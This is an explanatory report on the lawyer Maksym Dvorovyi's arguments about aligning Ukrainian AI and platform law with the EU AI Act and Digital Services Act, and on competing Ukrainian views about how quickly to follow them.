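# Maksym Dvorovyi on Aligning Ukrainian AI Law with the EU AI Act

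## Who Maksym Dvorovyi is and what Ukraine is asked to adopt

Maksym Dvorovyi is a Ukrainian lawyer who specialises in media law and the regulation of online platforms. He is senior legal counsel at Digital Security Lab Ukraine, a non-governmental organisation that works on human rights online. His main task there is to align Ukrainian law in these two fields with European Union law. Ukraine became a candidate for EU membership in June 2022. A candidate must be ready to apply the whole body of EU law, the acquis, on the day it joins. Since 2024 the acquis has included the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

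Dvorovyi writes mainly about the Digital Services Act, or DSA (Regulation (EU) 2022/2065), which sets the duties of online platforms and other intermediaries. He has written very little about the AI Act, but his arguments about the DSA also bear on it, mostly by inference, because a candidate country faces much the same problems with both laws. Both divide enforcement between national authorities and the European Commission, and neither can apply in Ukraine as EU law before accession.

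### Career

Dvorovyi has worked on Ukrainian media reform since 2015, according to Tech Policy Press' contributor page *Maksym Dvorovyi*. An older profile in DW Akademie's *Leading the way* describes his work at CEDEM, a Ukrainian NGO, on broadcast regulation and the creation of the public service broadcaster. He then became assistant to the chair of parliament's committee on information policy. CircleID's *Maksym Dvorovyi* lists that job and a fellowship with the free-expression group ARTICLE 19. He helped draft the Law on Media, which parliament passed in December 2022.

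International Media Support (IMS) is a Danish organisation that supports journalism in countries at war or in political transition. Its speaker page *Maksym Dvorovyi*, from a 2025 conference, describes him as a member of Ukraine's negotiating group on EU accession for media and digital transformation, and as one of the people drafting the law that will implement the DSA. His drafting role is relevant to his criticism of the ways Ukraine might adopt the DSA. He still gave the Lab as his affiliation in June 2026.

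He is also a doctoral student at the National University of Kyiv-Mohyla Academy, studying the "Brussels effect" on platform regulation in Ukraine. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term in 2012 for the way EU rules spread beyond the EU's borders. A company that wants European customers must follow European rules, and often finds it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to follow several sets of rules. Foreign governments then copy those rules into their own law. Besides this market pressure, Ukraine must adopt the rules to join the EU.

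Part of the Lab's work is technical. According to *Digital Security Lab Ukraine*, by the Ukrainian human rights organisation Center for Civil Liberties, its staff audit the digital security of journalists and activists, help them protect accounts and devices, and run trainings. They also oppose unjustified blocking and restrictions by the state or companies. The Lab's most visible lawyer on AI is Dvorovyi's colleague Tetiana Avdieieva. She sits on the expert committee on AI under Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation and, according to Center for Civil Liberties' *Tetiana Avdieieva*, co-wrote most of the state's regulatory documents on AI. The Lab's position on an AI question is therefore not necessarily Dvorovyi's.

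### The texts that carry Dvorovyi's views

His part in these texts varies a good deal, from sole author to one expert among many:

- Council of Europe's *Юридичний висновок щодо проєкту Закону України* (2025), a legal opinion of February 2025 on a Ukrainian bill about "reliable information" and information security. Co-author, with David Banisar.
- *Правове регулювання провайдерів цифрових платформ в Україні* ("Legal regulation of digital platform providers in Ukraine"), an academic paper of 2025. Sole author.
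- Wahlqvist, Dvorovyi and Shengelia (2025), *Risk Assessment a Good Practice for Curbing Disinformation?*, an opinion piece of May 2025 in favour of the DSA's rule that the largest platforms must assess the risks they pose to society. Co-author.
- IMS's *Recommendations for Moldovan and Ukrainian legislators and regulators for mitigating systemic risk* (2025), published in December 2025. One of thirteen members of an expert group, who did not necessarily agree on every point.
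- *Захист прав користувачів цифрових платформ державою* ("State protection of the rights of digital platform users"), an academic paper of 2026 on the problems of implementing the DSA in Ukraine. Sole author.
- Rud, Burdiak and colleagues (2026), *Operational Readiness for DSA Alignment*, a checklist for candidate countries published in April 2026. One of fifteen contributing authors.
- Krivokapić and Muftić (2026), *Transposing the EU Digital Acquis*, a policy paper of June 2026 on how candidates can prepare for EU digital law. One of four expert contributors.

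Very little of this concerns AI directly. The two papers Dvorovyi wrote alone deal with platforms and contain nothing on the AI Act. The IMS expert group discusses the trouble that AI-generated content and impersonation cause for elections, which is more a platform problem than a question of AI law. The April 2026 checklist mentions the AI Act once, in a line advising governments to check that their DSA legislation is compatible with it.

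The remaining text, the June 2026 paper, uses the AI Act as one of its main examples. Djordje Krivokapić and Nasir Muftić, both legal academics, wrote it and present its policy positions as their own. Dvorovyi contributed expertise. It is reasonable to suppose that he is sympathetic to the general approach, since much of it matches what he has written about the DSA, but none of the seven texts contains a statement about the AI Act that is his alone.

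### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act sets stricter requirements for uses of AI that pose a higher risk to human rights and security, as European Pravda's *What regulatory changes in AI should Ukraine prepare for?* (2026) explains. The same program can therefore face almost no requirements in one setting and be heavily regulated in another.

The top tier covers practices that the Act bans outright. An employer may not use software to infer from call-centre camera footage which workers are bored or angry, unless the purpose is medical or safety-related. The Act also bans scoring citizens on their general social behaviour when the score leads to unjustified bad treatment.

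High-risk systems, the next category below the banned ones, are legal but carry strict duties. A typical example is a program that ranks job applicants by their CVs. Its maker must manage risks throughout the product's life, check the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the program so that a person can supervise and overrule it. The employer who uses it must, among other duties, put a competent person in charge of that supervision. The Act's list of high-risk uses also includes some in education, credit scoring and policing.

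The main duty for a third group is to tell people that AI is involved. If a bank puts a chatbot on its website, customers must be able to tell they are not talking to a human, and anyone who publishes a realistic fake video must disclose that it is artificial. Most other software, such as a spam filter, falls into none of these groups, and the Act imposes almost no requirements on it.

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks. One example is the model behind a writing assistant that a student uses for essays. Providers of these models must document them, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them for large-scale risks and report serious incidents.

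The Act's rules on identifying people by their faces or other bodily data are especially contentious in wartime Ukraine, as is its exclusion of AI used only for military, defence or national-security purposes.

The AI Act's rules take effect in stages. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of its "Omnibus" package to simplify EU digital law. Kozhukhar and Petrenko (2026), in *Regulation of artificial intelligence*, cite the resulting uncertainty as one reason Ukraine's government chose a gradual approach, which it had set out in a White Paper in June 2024.

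According to Krivokapić and Muftić, national bodies supervise domestic actors, and the Commission supervises the providers of general-purpose models. The national bodies are market surveillance authorities, which check AI systems and can act against unlawful ones, and notified bodies, which certify certain products before they go on sale. An AI Board of member-state representatives coordinates enforcement. If a Kyiv firm built a CV-ranking tool on a large American model after Ukraine joined the EU, a Ukrainian authority would check the tool, while the Commission would deal with the American company about the model. Before accession, Ukraine can set up its own authorities under national law, but the Commission has no power to act on Ukraine's behalf.

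Some Ukrainian companies already have to comply with the Act because it also covers foreign firms that sell AI systems in the EU. European Pravda counts more than 240 AI companies in Ukraine and estimates the market at nearly $420 million in 2025, with a significant share of the sector exporting or planning to. A Ukrainian copy of the Act would impose new rules on firms that sell only in Ukraine, while exporters to the EU would face rules at home that they already have to meet abroad.

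### Why a regulation is harder to copy than a directive

EU law comes in two main forms, and the enlargement process developed around the easier one, the directive, which sets a result and leaves each country to write the national law that achieves it. A candidate country can do this before joining, as Ukraine did with the rules for video-sharing platforms in the EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive. Those rules oblige platforms such as YouTube and TikTok to protect children from harmful videos and give users a way to complain. Ukraine reproduced them in Article 28 of its Law on Media. Dvorovyi writes in his 2025 paper that the national broadcasting regulator registered the first platforms under Ukrainian jurisdiction in February 2025.

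An EU regulation binds people and companies in every member state directly and in the same words, without needing a national law to take effect. The AI Act and the DSA are regulations, as are most of the thirty-odd major digital laws the EU has adopted over the past decade. Krivokapić and Muftić point out that the EU designed its negotiating chapters when directives still dominated, and that it has issued no official guidance on how a candidate country should change its own law to match a regulation before joining.

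Ukraine's parliament could translate the AI Act and pass it, but a Ukrainian statute cannot give powers to the European Commission or give Ukraine a seat on the AI Board, so no institution would carry out parts of the copied text. A candidate country can instead achieve what Krivokapić and Muftić call "functional alignment". It can repeal national rules that contradict the EU regulation, adjust definitions and procedures in existing laws, and set up the bodies that will later enforce the regulation. It can also pass a stand-by law that takes effect only on the day of accession. Lawmakers may copy the EU wording, restate its substance in national legal language, or refer to the EU act by name. The last method is rare and hard to use, partly for constitutional reasons.

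Krivokapić and Muftić hold that a country cannot feasibly align with the rest of EU digital law, including the AI Act, until its data-protection law is at the level of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

In December 2025 the IMS expert group wrote that candidate countries must align their legislation with the acquis, including the DSA. Three months later the Commission told a workshop that candidates were "neither asked nor required to implement national legislation that fully mimics the DSA" before accession, and should concentrate on "operational readiness". The two statements are compatible if the full duty applies from the day of accession and everything earlier is preparation. Legislators still have to guess how much preparation is enough, and Rud and colleagues drew up their checklist because the Commission had not said what readiness means in practice. The Commission was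 speaking only about the DSA. Extending its point to the AI Act is an inference, though a natural one because the two laws divide enforcement in similar ways.

### Where the accession talks stand

The EU formally opened negotiations with Ukraine in June 2024. It groups EU law into thematic clusters, and all member states must agree to open each cluster and again to close it. In March 2026 Ukraine received the Commission's conditions for every cluster, including one to bring national law into line with European standards on AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine Will Have Its Own Legal Framework* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian legal news site SUD.UA. In April Ukraine approved a national programme for adapting its legislation to EU law, and the programme provides for a separate law on AI. By mid-June a parliamentary working group of more than 100 people had held its first meeting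 on the bill and was still discussing the bill's concept and structure.

Institutional contacts began earlier. In July 2025 the Ministry of Digital Transformation started a project with Commission support to align Ukraine's approach with the AI Act, and the first workshops, in October, drew more than 150 participants, as the ministry reported in *AI regulation* (2025). The Commission also gave Ukraine observer status at the AI Board. At its first high-level meeting, on 24 October 2025, the Ukrainian delegation presented its plans for adopting the AI Act and said it needed support in building regulatory institutions, according to the ministry's *Ukraine joins the European AI Board* (2025). As observers, Ukrainian officials can take part in the Board's discussions and see how member states are adapting to the law while their own bill is at an early stage.

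Ukraine's formal plans for the DSA are further along. Its Association Agreement with the EU does not mention the DSA, so the commitment rests on Ukraine's own accession documents. The main one is a rule-of-law roadmap, which the government approved in May 2025 and which schedules the drafting and passage of a DSA law for the fourth quarter of 2026. In his 2026 paper, Dvorovyi calls this timetable fairly fast and warns that lawmakers first have to solve several conceptual problems, because the EU built the DSA for a single market to which Ukraine does not yet belong. When he wrote the paper early that year, parliament had only one platform bill before it, which deputies had registered in March 2024.

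## Dvorovyi's case against copying EU digital law without adapting it

Dvorovyi is helping to draft Ukraine's DSA law, but he objects to copying the EU text before accession and giving a Ukrainian authority the work that the European Commission does for member states. In his 2026 paper on the DSA, he argues that this could lead to new restrictions on the people the law should protect.

### How a copied law could end in blocking

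Platforms do most of the work under the DSA. They must give users an easy way to report illegal content, run an internal system for disputes, explain how they recommend posts, and avoid interfaces that manipulate people's choices. As Dvorovyi reads the law, users should need a regulator only when a platform fails to do these things. The law therefore depends on most providers cooperating and on a regulator strong enough to deal with those that do not.

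In the EU, each provider answers to the regulator of one lead member state, where it has its main establishment. The Irish regulator, for example, supervises a platform with its European headquarters in Dublin even when a complaint comes from Poland. A company with no EU establishment must appoint a legal representative in a member state, which then becomes its lead state. Companies therefore avoid 27 separate compliance operations, and users have one clearly responsible authority. The Commission has the main role in supervising the largest platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It can ask the lead state's regulator for information, but it decides on penalties itself. Dvorovyi thinks these arrangements helped get the DSA started and kept American technology companies from actively resisting it until Donald Trump's election in 2024.

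Before accession, Ukraine has neither arrangement. It could copy the DSA's rule covering any service offered to people in the territory, wherever the provider is based, and give its own regulator the Commission's role. But a large American platform could refuse that regulator's request to extend the DSA's protections to Ukrainian users. A fine would have little effect on a company with no assets in the country. Dvorovyi concludes that blocking the platform may be the only measure left. People would then lose a source of information, their archives and their correspondence, and businesses would lose a place to trade.

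To get round this problem, the Bosnian organisation Zašto ne advises Western Balkan governments to limit national regulation of the largest platforms, because they lack the capacity for it. It also supports a regional approach, in which a platform might appoint one representative for several countries. Dvorovyi does not think Ukraine can adopt this approach, which is partly why he sees national enforcement against the largest platforms as one of the main scenarios. He complains that Ukraine has had almost no serious debate about such enforcement.

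The evidence that platforms would refuse comes mostly from an earlier text, Banisar and Dvorovyi's *Legal Opinion on the Draft Law of Ukraine* (2025), which reviewed a bill that obliged platforms based in the EU to communicate with Ukrainian authorities. They found that the platforms' EU entities have no legal duty to reply, and that creating one would take an agreement between Ukraine and the EU. Meta, Google and Telegram had already indicated that their EU contact points would not deal with authorities outside the EU. Telegram had never answered Ukraine's broadcasting regulator, although 73% of Ukrainians in a 2024 survey named Telegram as their main source of news. This is good evidence of how companies treat requests they are free to ignore, but weaker evidence of how they would treat a binding law if refusing might mean losing the Ukrainian market.

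The same opinion suggests that banning officials from using a particular platform may be a permissible, milder alternative to blocking. If the real target was Telegram, Banisar and Dvorovyi preferred sanctions against its owner, and they recommended adding platform blocking to the sanctions law, with a duty to state the reasons. So Dvorovyi does not rule out blocking entirely. His main point still holds, because neither sanctions nor a ban on officials' use would give ordinary Ukrainian users a working complaints system.

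Any blocking would also have to meet the standards of the European Court of Human Rights, and Dvorovyi cites the Court's 2020 judgment in *OOO Flavus and Others v. Russia*. Russia had blocked entire opposition news sites without specifying the offending material and without a court decision that it was illegal. The Court found a violation of freedom of expression and described blocking a whole website as an extreme measure. On the same day, it decided three related Russian cases, which included sites that became inaccessible because they shared an internet address with a blocked one, and a whole site that Russia blocked over a single page or file (Voorhoof 2020, *ECtHR*).

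Banisar and Dvorovyi read *Flavus* as requiring a state to justify blocking a whole site separately from its order against the illegal item. The bill they reviewed failed this test badly, since a platform's failure to delete two items could have been enough to start the blocking procedure. *Flavus* applies less closely to Dvorovyi's own scenario, because Russia acted against what the sites published, whereas Ukraine would be acting against a company's refusal to follow procedural duties. A court would still have to weigh the loss of lawful speech on the blocked platform.

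Dvorovyi is more cautious because Ukraine is under martial law, which allows the state to impose extra restrictions on rights. He is also concerned that the two obvious regulators, one for broadcasting and one for telecoms and post, lack the money and staff to protect consumers properly in the fields they already cover. He argues that extra powers could only make them worse at regulating, even if those powers covered only platforms based in Ukraine.

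### The mixed model for Ukraine and Moldova

Dvorovyi's paper explains what can go wrong and does not set out a replacement. The June 2026 paper by Krivokapić and Muftić, to which he contributed expertise, goes further. It sorts EU digital regulations by who enforces them and recommends a different kind of preparation for each type:

| Enforcement | Examples | If accession is near | If accession is distant |
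|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly national authorities | General Data Protection Regulation | Full alignment through national law | The same |
| Shared with the Commission | DSA, AI Act | Stand-by laws and preparation of institutions | Study of the gaps and creation of institutions, then temporary laws or partial alignment |
| Almost entirely the Commission | Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for the biggest technology companies | Minimal alignment | Adjustments to sectoral laws |

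Krivokapić and Muftić's matrix has no separate row for the AI Act, which falls under the shared type, or for Ukraine and Moldova. They place these two countries between the near and distant candidates because political integration has sped up while institutions remain constrained. They propose a hybrid approach in which the two countries adopt selected high-priority parts of EU law early, build institutions and safeguards for rights at the same time, and leave the rest of EU law for accession.

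They argue against relying on stand-by laws alone because Ukraine would have no rules in sensitive areas while the talks last. A government under pressure may then invent its own rules, which may later clash with EU law. The bill that Banisar and Dvorovyi reviewed seems to be an example. It applied duties that the EU designed for video-sharing services to platforms in general. It also turned the DSA's requirement that platforms tell an authority how they responded to an order into a requirement to delete content.

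Krivokapić and Muftić list platform governance, disinformation, foreign interference, elections and the media as sensitive areas. They do not list AI, although they note elsewhere that many candidate countries increasingly treat the AI Act as a priority. Supporters of early AI rules and supporters of waiting could both cite the hybrid model. Its only clear implication here is that Ukraine should not reproduce the Commission's functions, which is also Dvorovyi's position.

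### A hiring system and a foreign model

Everything that follows about the two cases is inference. Dvorovyi's argument fits one of them much better than the other.

A retail chain in Lviv might rank job applicants with software from a Kyiv firm. National authorities supervise such high-risk systems even inside the EU, so Ukraine would not have to replace the Commission, and both companies are subject to Ukrainian law. The Ukrainian authority could demand documents, impose fines or order the chain to stop using the program. Of Dvorovyi's objections, only the weakness of the regulators fully applies here.

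An American company that supplies the software over the internet can ignore a letter from Kyiv as easily as a platform can. But the AI Act regulates AI systems partly as products, and it puts duties on importers, distributors and business users as well as makers. A similar Ukrainian law would let the authority order the Lviv chain to stop using the tool without cutting off anyone else's access. The DSA model doesn't give the authority a similar target, because a platform's users are mostly the people the law protects.

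The lead-state problem also largely disappears. Under EU product rules, each member state's authority can act against an unsafe system on its own market, whichever country the maker comes from. Ukraine could build something similar before accession with much less distortion than copying the DSA would cause. However, the burden falls on the employer, who may run a small business and be unable to make a foreign supplier hand over its technical documentation.

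Copying the EU's product rules would not by itself make Ukrainian approval valid in the EU. The Kyiv firm must still comply with the AI Act to sell its hiring tool in Germany, whatever a Ukrainian inspector decides. Makers of hiring systems can assess their own compliance, but some other products need a certificate from an outside body, and a Ukrainian body could issue a valid one only under an agreement with the EU. Banisar and Dvorovyi found the same obstacle with platforms. Ukraine also risks acting before the EU does. In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone the high-risk rules until December 2027, as Ekonomichna Pravda's *Щось пішло не так* (2026) reported, so a Ukrainian copy that took effect earlier would bind the Lviv chain before its competitors in Warsaw.

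A foreign general-purpose model is much closer to Dvorovyi's platform, because the Commission supervises its provider. If Ukraine gave the Commission's job to its own regulator, the result would be what Bajčeta, Adamović and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Governance in the EU and Beyond*, call "regulatory compression", in which a national government takes on functions that belong to the Commission inside the EU. They studied Croatia, Serbia and Montenegro, but Ukraine would have the same difficulty. The regulator might ask an American company for the safety evaluations of its best model and get no answer. The regulator's last resort would be to cut off access to the model, but Ukrainian firms with products built on it would then lose their supplier.

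The comparison with platforms has limits even here. A company can usually switch to a rival model more easily than a person can move an audience and years of messages to another social network. Some models can be downloaded, and a regulator cannot block a copy already running on a server in Kharkiv. Ukraine also has less to gain from enforcing the model rules itself, because a provider often sells the same model everywhere, whereas a platform can limit its DSA complaint tools to EU users. If the Commission makes a provider test a model or fix a fault, users in Ukraine will probably benefit too. They can already read the provider's published summary of its training material. These are strong reasons to leave the model rules in a stand-by law, and the hiring case gives no comparable reason to wait.

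### Who would enforce a Ukrainian AI law

The AI Act requires each member state to name at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the bodies that certify products. Both must act independently and impartially. The state must give them adequate money and equipment, and enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. A market surveillance authority can inspect a high-risk system's documentation, training data and, under strict conditions, source code, work that an office of generalist lawyers could not do. It can also order the maker to correct the system or withdraw it from the market.

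Ukraine must show progress before it joins the EU. Taras Kachka, the deputy prime minister for European integration, explained the conditions to parliament's digital committee on 30 June 2026. According to the transcript, the chapter on digital transformation and media has one benchmark for legislation, including AI law, and another for the administrative capacity to enforce it. The relevant regulators must also be fully independent by accession. The government has scheduled the DSA law for around January 2028, over a year after the date Dvorovyi had called fairly fast, and the AI law for December 2028.

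The government prefers a single digital regulator, which Kachka described as Ukraine's own idea, not an EU requirement. Another government speaker said it would be built from the existing telecoms regulator, the NCEC, and take responsibility for the DSA. The government would consider adding AI if the working group on the AI bill agreed. Volodymyr Ariev, a member of the committee, wanted to begin with the single regulator because Ukraine might otherwise create many separate bodies and have to merge them later. Saving on staff is attractive, but the NCEC is one of the two regulators that Dvorovyi had described a few months earlier as short of money and people. Supervising telecoms networks is also poor preparation for judging whether a hiring program discriminates against women.

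In a 2026 study of AI legislation, the Research Service of the Verkhovna Rada, Ukraine's parliament, compared how EU countries divide AI supervision. Lithuania uses its communications regulator for market surveillance and its innovation agency as notifying authority. A Czech bill splits supervision between the central bank, the data-protection office and the telecoms office. Poland plans a new commission, while Spain has a specialised AI agency and leaves some powers with sectoral regulators. For Ukraine, the Research Service favours one coordinating centre, with sectoral regulators keeping their own fields and an independent data-protection authority handling biometrics, profiling and automated decisions. It warns that without data-protection reform, Ukraine could end up with AI rules that formally match EU law but protect people poorly. This division would suit the hiring case better than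 giving everything to the NCEC, because a CV-ranking program profiles people from their personal data.

Independence is harder to arrange than a division of labour. Banisar and Dvorovyi noted that a fully independent regulator would require an amendment to Ukraine's constitution, which cannot happen under martial law, so meeting the EU's condition depends partly on when the war ends. An ordinary statute could still achieve a good deal. The readiness checklist by Rud, Dvorovyi and colleagues covers a legal ban on instructions from government or companies, protection of the leadership against arbitrary dismissal, and control over the regulator's own budget. It also includes whether the state has drawn up a staffing plan and set money aside. These tests concern the DSA, but they would apply directly to a single regulator that handled both laws. The AI Act's wording on independence is milder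 because, unlike the DSA, it does not expressly forbid instructions to every authority.

The government plans to prepare the regulator before giving it its full duties. Slides by Dubno, in *UkrAIne*, put building the regulator's capacity in a first stage, alongside voluntary codes and a sandbox where companies can test products, and implementing the AI Act in a second. The AI bill's working group also discussed preparing the regulator at its first meeting, SUD.UA reported. Some of the training planned so far has a different purpose. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's draft *Operational Plan of measures for implementation in 2026–2028* would train at least 500 officials a year to manage AI projects, which may help ministries use AI but will not teach anyone to inspect it. The plan also includes a website where developers can assess their systems' ethical risks, but a regulator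 will learn little from it because the assessment is voluntary.

A serious reply to Dvorovyi's worry about overloading weak regulators is that a body with no duties has little reason to hire inspectors and no cases to learn from. Krivokapić and Muftić count practical enforcement experience as part of capacity and want countries to build it alongside the law. Bajčeta and colleagues found that Montenegro's institutions were waiting for legal mandates before reorganising and had no operational systems for enforcing digital rules. But they also found that Croatia's regulators, which have had real duties and EU support for years, still have too few staff and gaps in their knowledge of AI.

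Both findings are consistent with starting narrowly. A Ukrainian authority could begin with a few high-risk domestic uses, such as hiring, and with powers over companies it can reach. It would gain experience without confronting a foreign provider. But it would need its own budget from the first day. Without one, new powers could easily make a weak regulator weaker, as Dvorovyi predicts.

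## Rival views on how closely and how soon to follow the AI Act

Once Ukraine joins the EU, the AI Act will apply there directly regardless of Ukrainian law, so the dispute is about the years before accession. The Ministry of Digital Transformation wants voluntary measures first and a binding law later. Some of its critics think even that law would follow the AI Act too closely, either for a country at war or for Ukrainian companies. Others want Ukraine to pass a law close to the AI Act soon.

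### Voluntary tools first, a binding law later

The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Ukraine* (2024) proposes introducing a binding law in two stages. In the first, which the ministry expected to last two or three years, companies prepare with the state's help and take on no new legal duties. In the second, parliament passes a law modelled on the AI Act, possibly with some provisions delayed. Deputy minister Oleksandr Bornyakov said in a ministry announcement that "first, we prepare companies for the requirements, and then we adopt a law".

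The central tool is a method for assessing how an AI product affects human rights. A developer answers a set of questions and gets a rating of low, medium or high impact. Kozhukhar and Petrenko explain that the method draws on HUDERIA, a Council of Europe framework for such assessments. In the regulatory sandbox, developers build or test a product while state experts check it against the whole of the future law. The state cannot take everyone, so it gives priority to products rated medium or high impact. The ministry planned an online legal advice platform for the rest.

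Companies can also sign the code of conduct of December 2024, promising to manage risks and report on how well they follow the code, but they risk only their reputation if they break these promises. The Kyiv firm with the CV-ranking program could use all these tools, discover that the program marks down women, and keep selling it without breaking any rule specific to AI. Existing laws on discrimination and personal data would still apply.

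The ministry proposed to address harm caused by the large foreign AI companies by borrowing the DSA's "trusted flaggers", organisations whose complaints a platform must handle first. Ukrainian NGOs would filter users' complaints about AI and pass the well-founded ones to companies such as OpenAI and Google. The ministry had preliminary agreements with two NGOs, Digital Security Lab and CEDEM, which are Dvorovyi's current and former employers. The scheme would work only if the companies agreed, because no Ukrainian law would oblige them to answer.

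The ministry's best argument for waiting is that an effective AI law needs a regulator, and it thought it extremely unlikely that Ukraine could pay for one during the war. It noted that Britain planned to spend £10 million just on preparing its existing regulators for AI. The ministry accepted that courts alone would enforce a ban too slowly, since a faulty AI system can repeat the same violation many times before a judge rules. Without a working regulator, most offenders would go unpunished because the state could not find them. The ministry also thought it unwise to be among the first countries to regulate, and its rule was to "learn from other people's mistakes, not your own".

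The ministry was not arguing for permanently lighter rules. It cited a survey in which 125 of 219 AI companies had their headquarters abroad, and concluded that Ukraine's AI sector mostly serves foreign markets and would gain little from a separate national standard. Britain and Japan can set their own rules because they have large domestic markets and are not trying to join the EU. But the minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, later sounded less committed to following the EU. "We definitely won't adopt European acts word for word," he said in June 2025, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine will not mirror EU AI rules* (2025). He added that Ukraine still had time and was not rushing.

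The timetable has moved several times. The White Paper called for drafting to begin as soon as the EU adopted the AI Act. Under one possible schedule, the Ukrainian draft would cover 20% of the Act in 2026 and 50% in 2027. In October 2025 the ministry gave 2030 as the date for bringing EU standards into law. The working group on the bill first met in June 2026, when the ministry declared Ukraine "ready for clear legislative rules" and promised a draft within the year, according to dev.ua's *In 2026, the Ministry of Digital Affairs plans to develop a law*. The government's target for the law is still December 2028, though Kachka told parliament's digital committee that an earlier date would be fine.

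By September the emphasis was back on preparation. Roman Kyslyi, the chief AI officer at the ministry's AI centre, told companies that the state would first help them adapt to the AI Act, "and only then do we adopt legislation". IT Ukraine Association's *Development of the AI Ecosystem and Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), which quotes him, describes the drafting of the law as still under discussion between government and industry.

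### A law shaped by war and technological sovereignty

Oleksii Kostenko heads a laboratory on immersive technologies and law at an institute of Ukraine's National Academy of Legal Sciences. He wants an AI law designed for Ukrainian conditions, with European approaches as only one of its sources. He argues in ZN.UA's *Чому війна змушує Україну розробляти власний закон про ШІ* (2026) that the EU wrote its Act for peaceful uses of AI, whereas Ukraine uses AI to guide drones and defend itself against Russian attacks.

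Kostenko would build the law around "defensive acceleration", an idea from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain. The state would steer technology to make defence cheaper than attack. His example is an AI-guided interceptor drone that costs a few thousand dollars and destroys a missile worth a million. If defenders can do this reliably, attacking becomes much less worthwhile.

Kostenko's other argument, which does not depend on the war, is that mechanically transferring the AI Act into Ukrainian law is a dead end, as he puts it in ZN.UA's *Цифровий суверенітет* (2026). Even the EU, with its detailed rules and investment in supercomputers, relies on foreign technology. He cites Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, which found that about 70% of foundation models come from the United States and that American companies control over 65% of Europe's cloud market.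 If Ukraine copied the rules without building its own data centres and models, it would take on the EU's restrictions but lack its technological capabilities. He proposes a Digital Code that would bring together the rules on data, algorithms, digital identity, virtual assets and robots.

The military argument is limited because the AI Act already excludes AI used only for defence, and civilian uses such as hiring software have little to do with drones. Kostenko's point about capabilities is stronger, but it is mainly an argument for investment. Ukraine could build data centres under a copy of the AI Act, and a law of its own would not guarantee them. His argument about timing is stronger still. A copied law would impose its burdens at once, while some of the main benefits, such as EU recognition of Ukrainian certificates, would have to wait for accession or a separate agreement.

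### The cost to Ukrainian firms

Another part of the business argument is that regulation is making Europe less competitive. *Пастка на €35 млн* ("The €35 million trap"), a Коментарі Україна blog post against copying the Act blindly, argues that Europe has chosen "hyper-regulation" and is losing capital to America, while the United States and China invest hundreds of billions in the most advanced models. Kira Rudyk, a member of parliament's digital committee, made a similar case to Kachka in June 2026. She said many European countries now admit the Act went too far and limits their ability to compete, and she wanted a Ukrainian version without those limits.

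Kachka conceded much of this. He said Ukraine's digital successes owe something to a liberal approach, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately, so full compliance is more of a problem for Ukraine than for the EU. But he saw no way around it, comparing accession to a video game in which a player needs a certain score, preferably 100%, to reach the next level. He said Ukraine had to fit within EU rules while staying competitive, without waiting for the EU to change them.

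The €35 million in the blog post's title is the AI Act's highest fine, reserved for banned practices such as social scoring, and it makes the risk to a typical Ukrainian firm look larger than it is. The maximum for a large company is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. A start-up with a turnover of €1 million could therefore be fined at most €70,000. Documentation and testing are probably a bigger burden for such a firm than the fines.

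Many firms will bear some of these costs even without a Ukrainian law. The technology lawyer Vladyslav Kaprytsia, in *ШІ у вашому продукті* (2026), argues that for most Ukrainian service companies the main risk lies in their contracts, because EU clients will pass their own duties on to suppliers. Most of these companies only use AI systems, and users have the lightest duties under the Act. But a firm that puts its brand on someone else's high-risk system takes on all the duties of the system's maker.

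The critics' case is therefore strongest for companies that sell only in Ukraine. Industry seems divided. The ministry said in the White Paper that only some businesses were sceptical of the AI Act and that most understood its approach, but the ministry was defending its own plan and is not the best judge of business opinion. The IT Ukraine Association, which represents technology companies, has asked for its members' expertise to shape the rules and did not reject alignment in its public account of the September talks.

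### A statute close to the AI Act

The strongest support for an early law came from the EU. According to the ministry's White Paper, EU officials told Ukraine and Moldova at a meeting in April 2024 not to leave AI unregulated while they waited for accession. They said Ukraine needed to put the Act into national law early, so that a competent supervisory body would exist by the time the Act began to apply directly. The officials also rejected the Council of Europe's AI convention as a substitute. They set no dates for individual provisions, which left Ukraine room to introduce them gradually.

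This makes the Commission's 2026 advice that candidates need not mimic the DSA before accession harder to extend to the AI Act. The only direct EU guidance on the AI Act reported by the ministry supports the opposite approach.

A draft law published in May 2026, *Проєкт Закону України «Про штучний інтелект»* ("Draft Law of Ukraine on Artificial Intelligence"), shows what a Ukrainian law that closely follows the AI Act might look like. It appeared on a Ukrainian constitutional-law website before the official working group first met, and it is not that group's bill. Its author may be the Supreme Court judge Ian Bernaziuk. His surname is in the file name, and two months earlier he gave a talk titled *Integration of AI into the Justice System of Ukraine* (2026).

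| | EU AI Act | Ukraine's voluntary stage | May 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding force | Binds companies directly | Voluntary, though existing laws still apply | Binding, with duties phased in over three years |
| Risk categories | Banned, high-risk, transparency duties, and largely unregulated uses; separate rules for general-purpose models | Low, medium or high impact on human rights | Much the same as the AI Act |
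| Duties | Depend on the category | Those a company chooses to accept | Close to the AI Act, with a Ukrainian regulator supervising models |
| Sanctions | Fines, corrections and withdrawal from the market | Damage to reputation | Corrections, bans and recalls; a separate law would set the fines |
| Remedies for the person harmed | Complaint to an authority; explanation of certain high-risk decisions | Courts and data-protection law | Complaint to the regulator; explanation of high-risk decisions |

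The draft goes beyond translating the AI Act. It would amend 27 other Ukrainian laws, and one of those amendments covers hiring. The Lviv retail chain would have to get its CV-ranking program checked for discrimination before using it, and tell applicants about the program in advance. A rejected applicant could demand a plain explanation of the program's role and complain to the regulator. Neither the draft nor the AI Act gives the applicant a right to compensation, so any claim for it would have to rest on other law.

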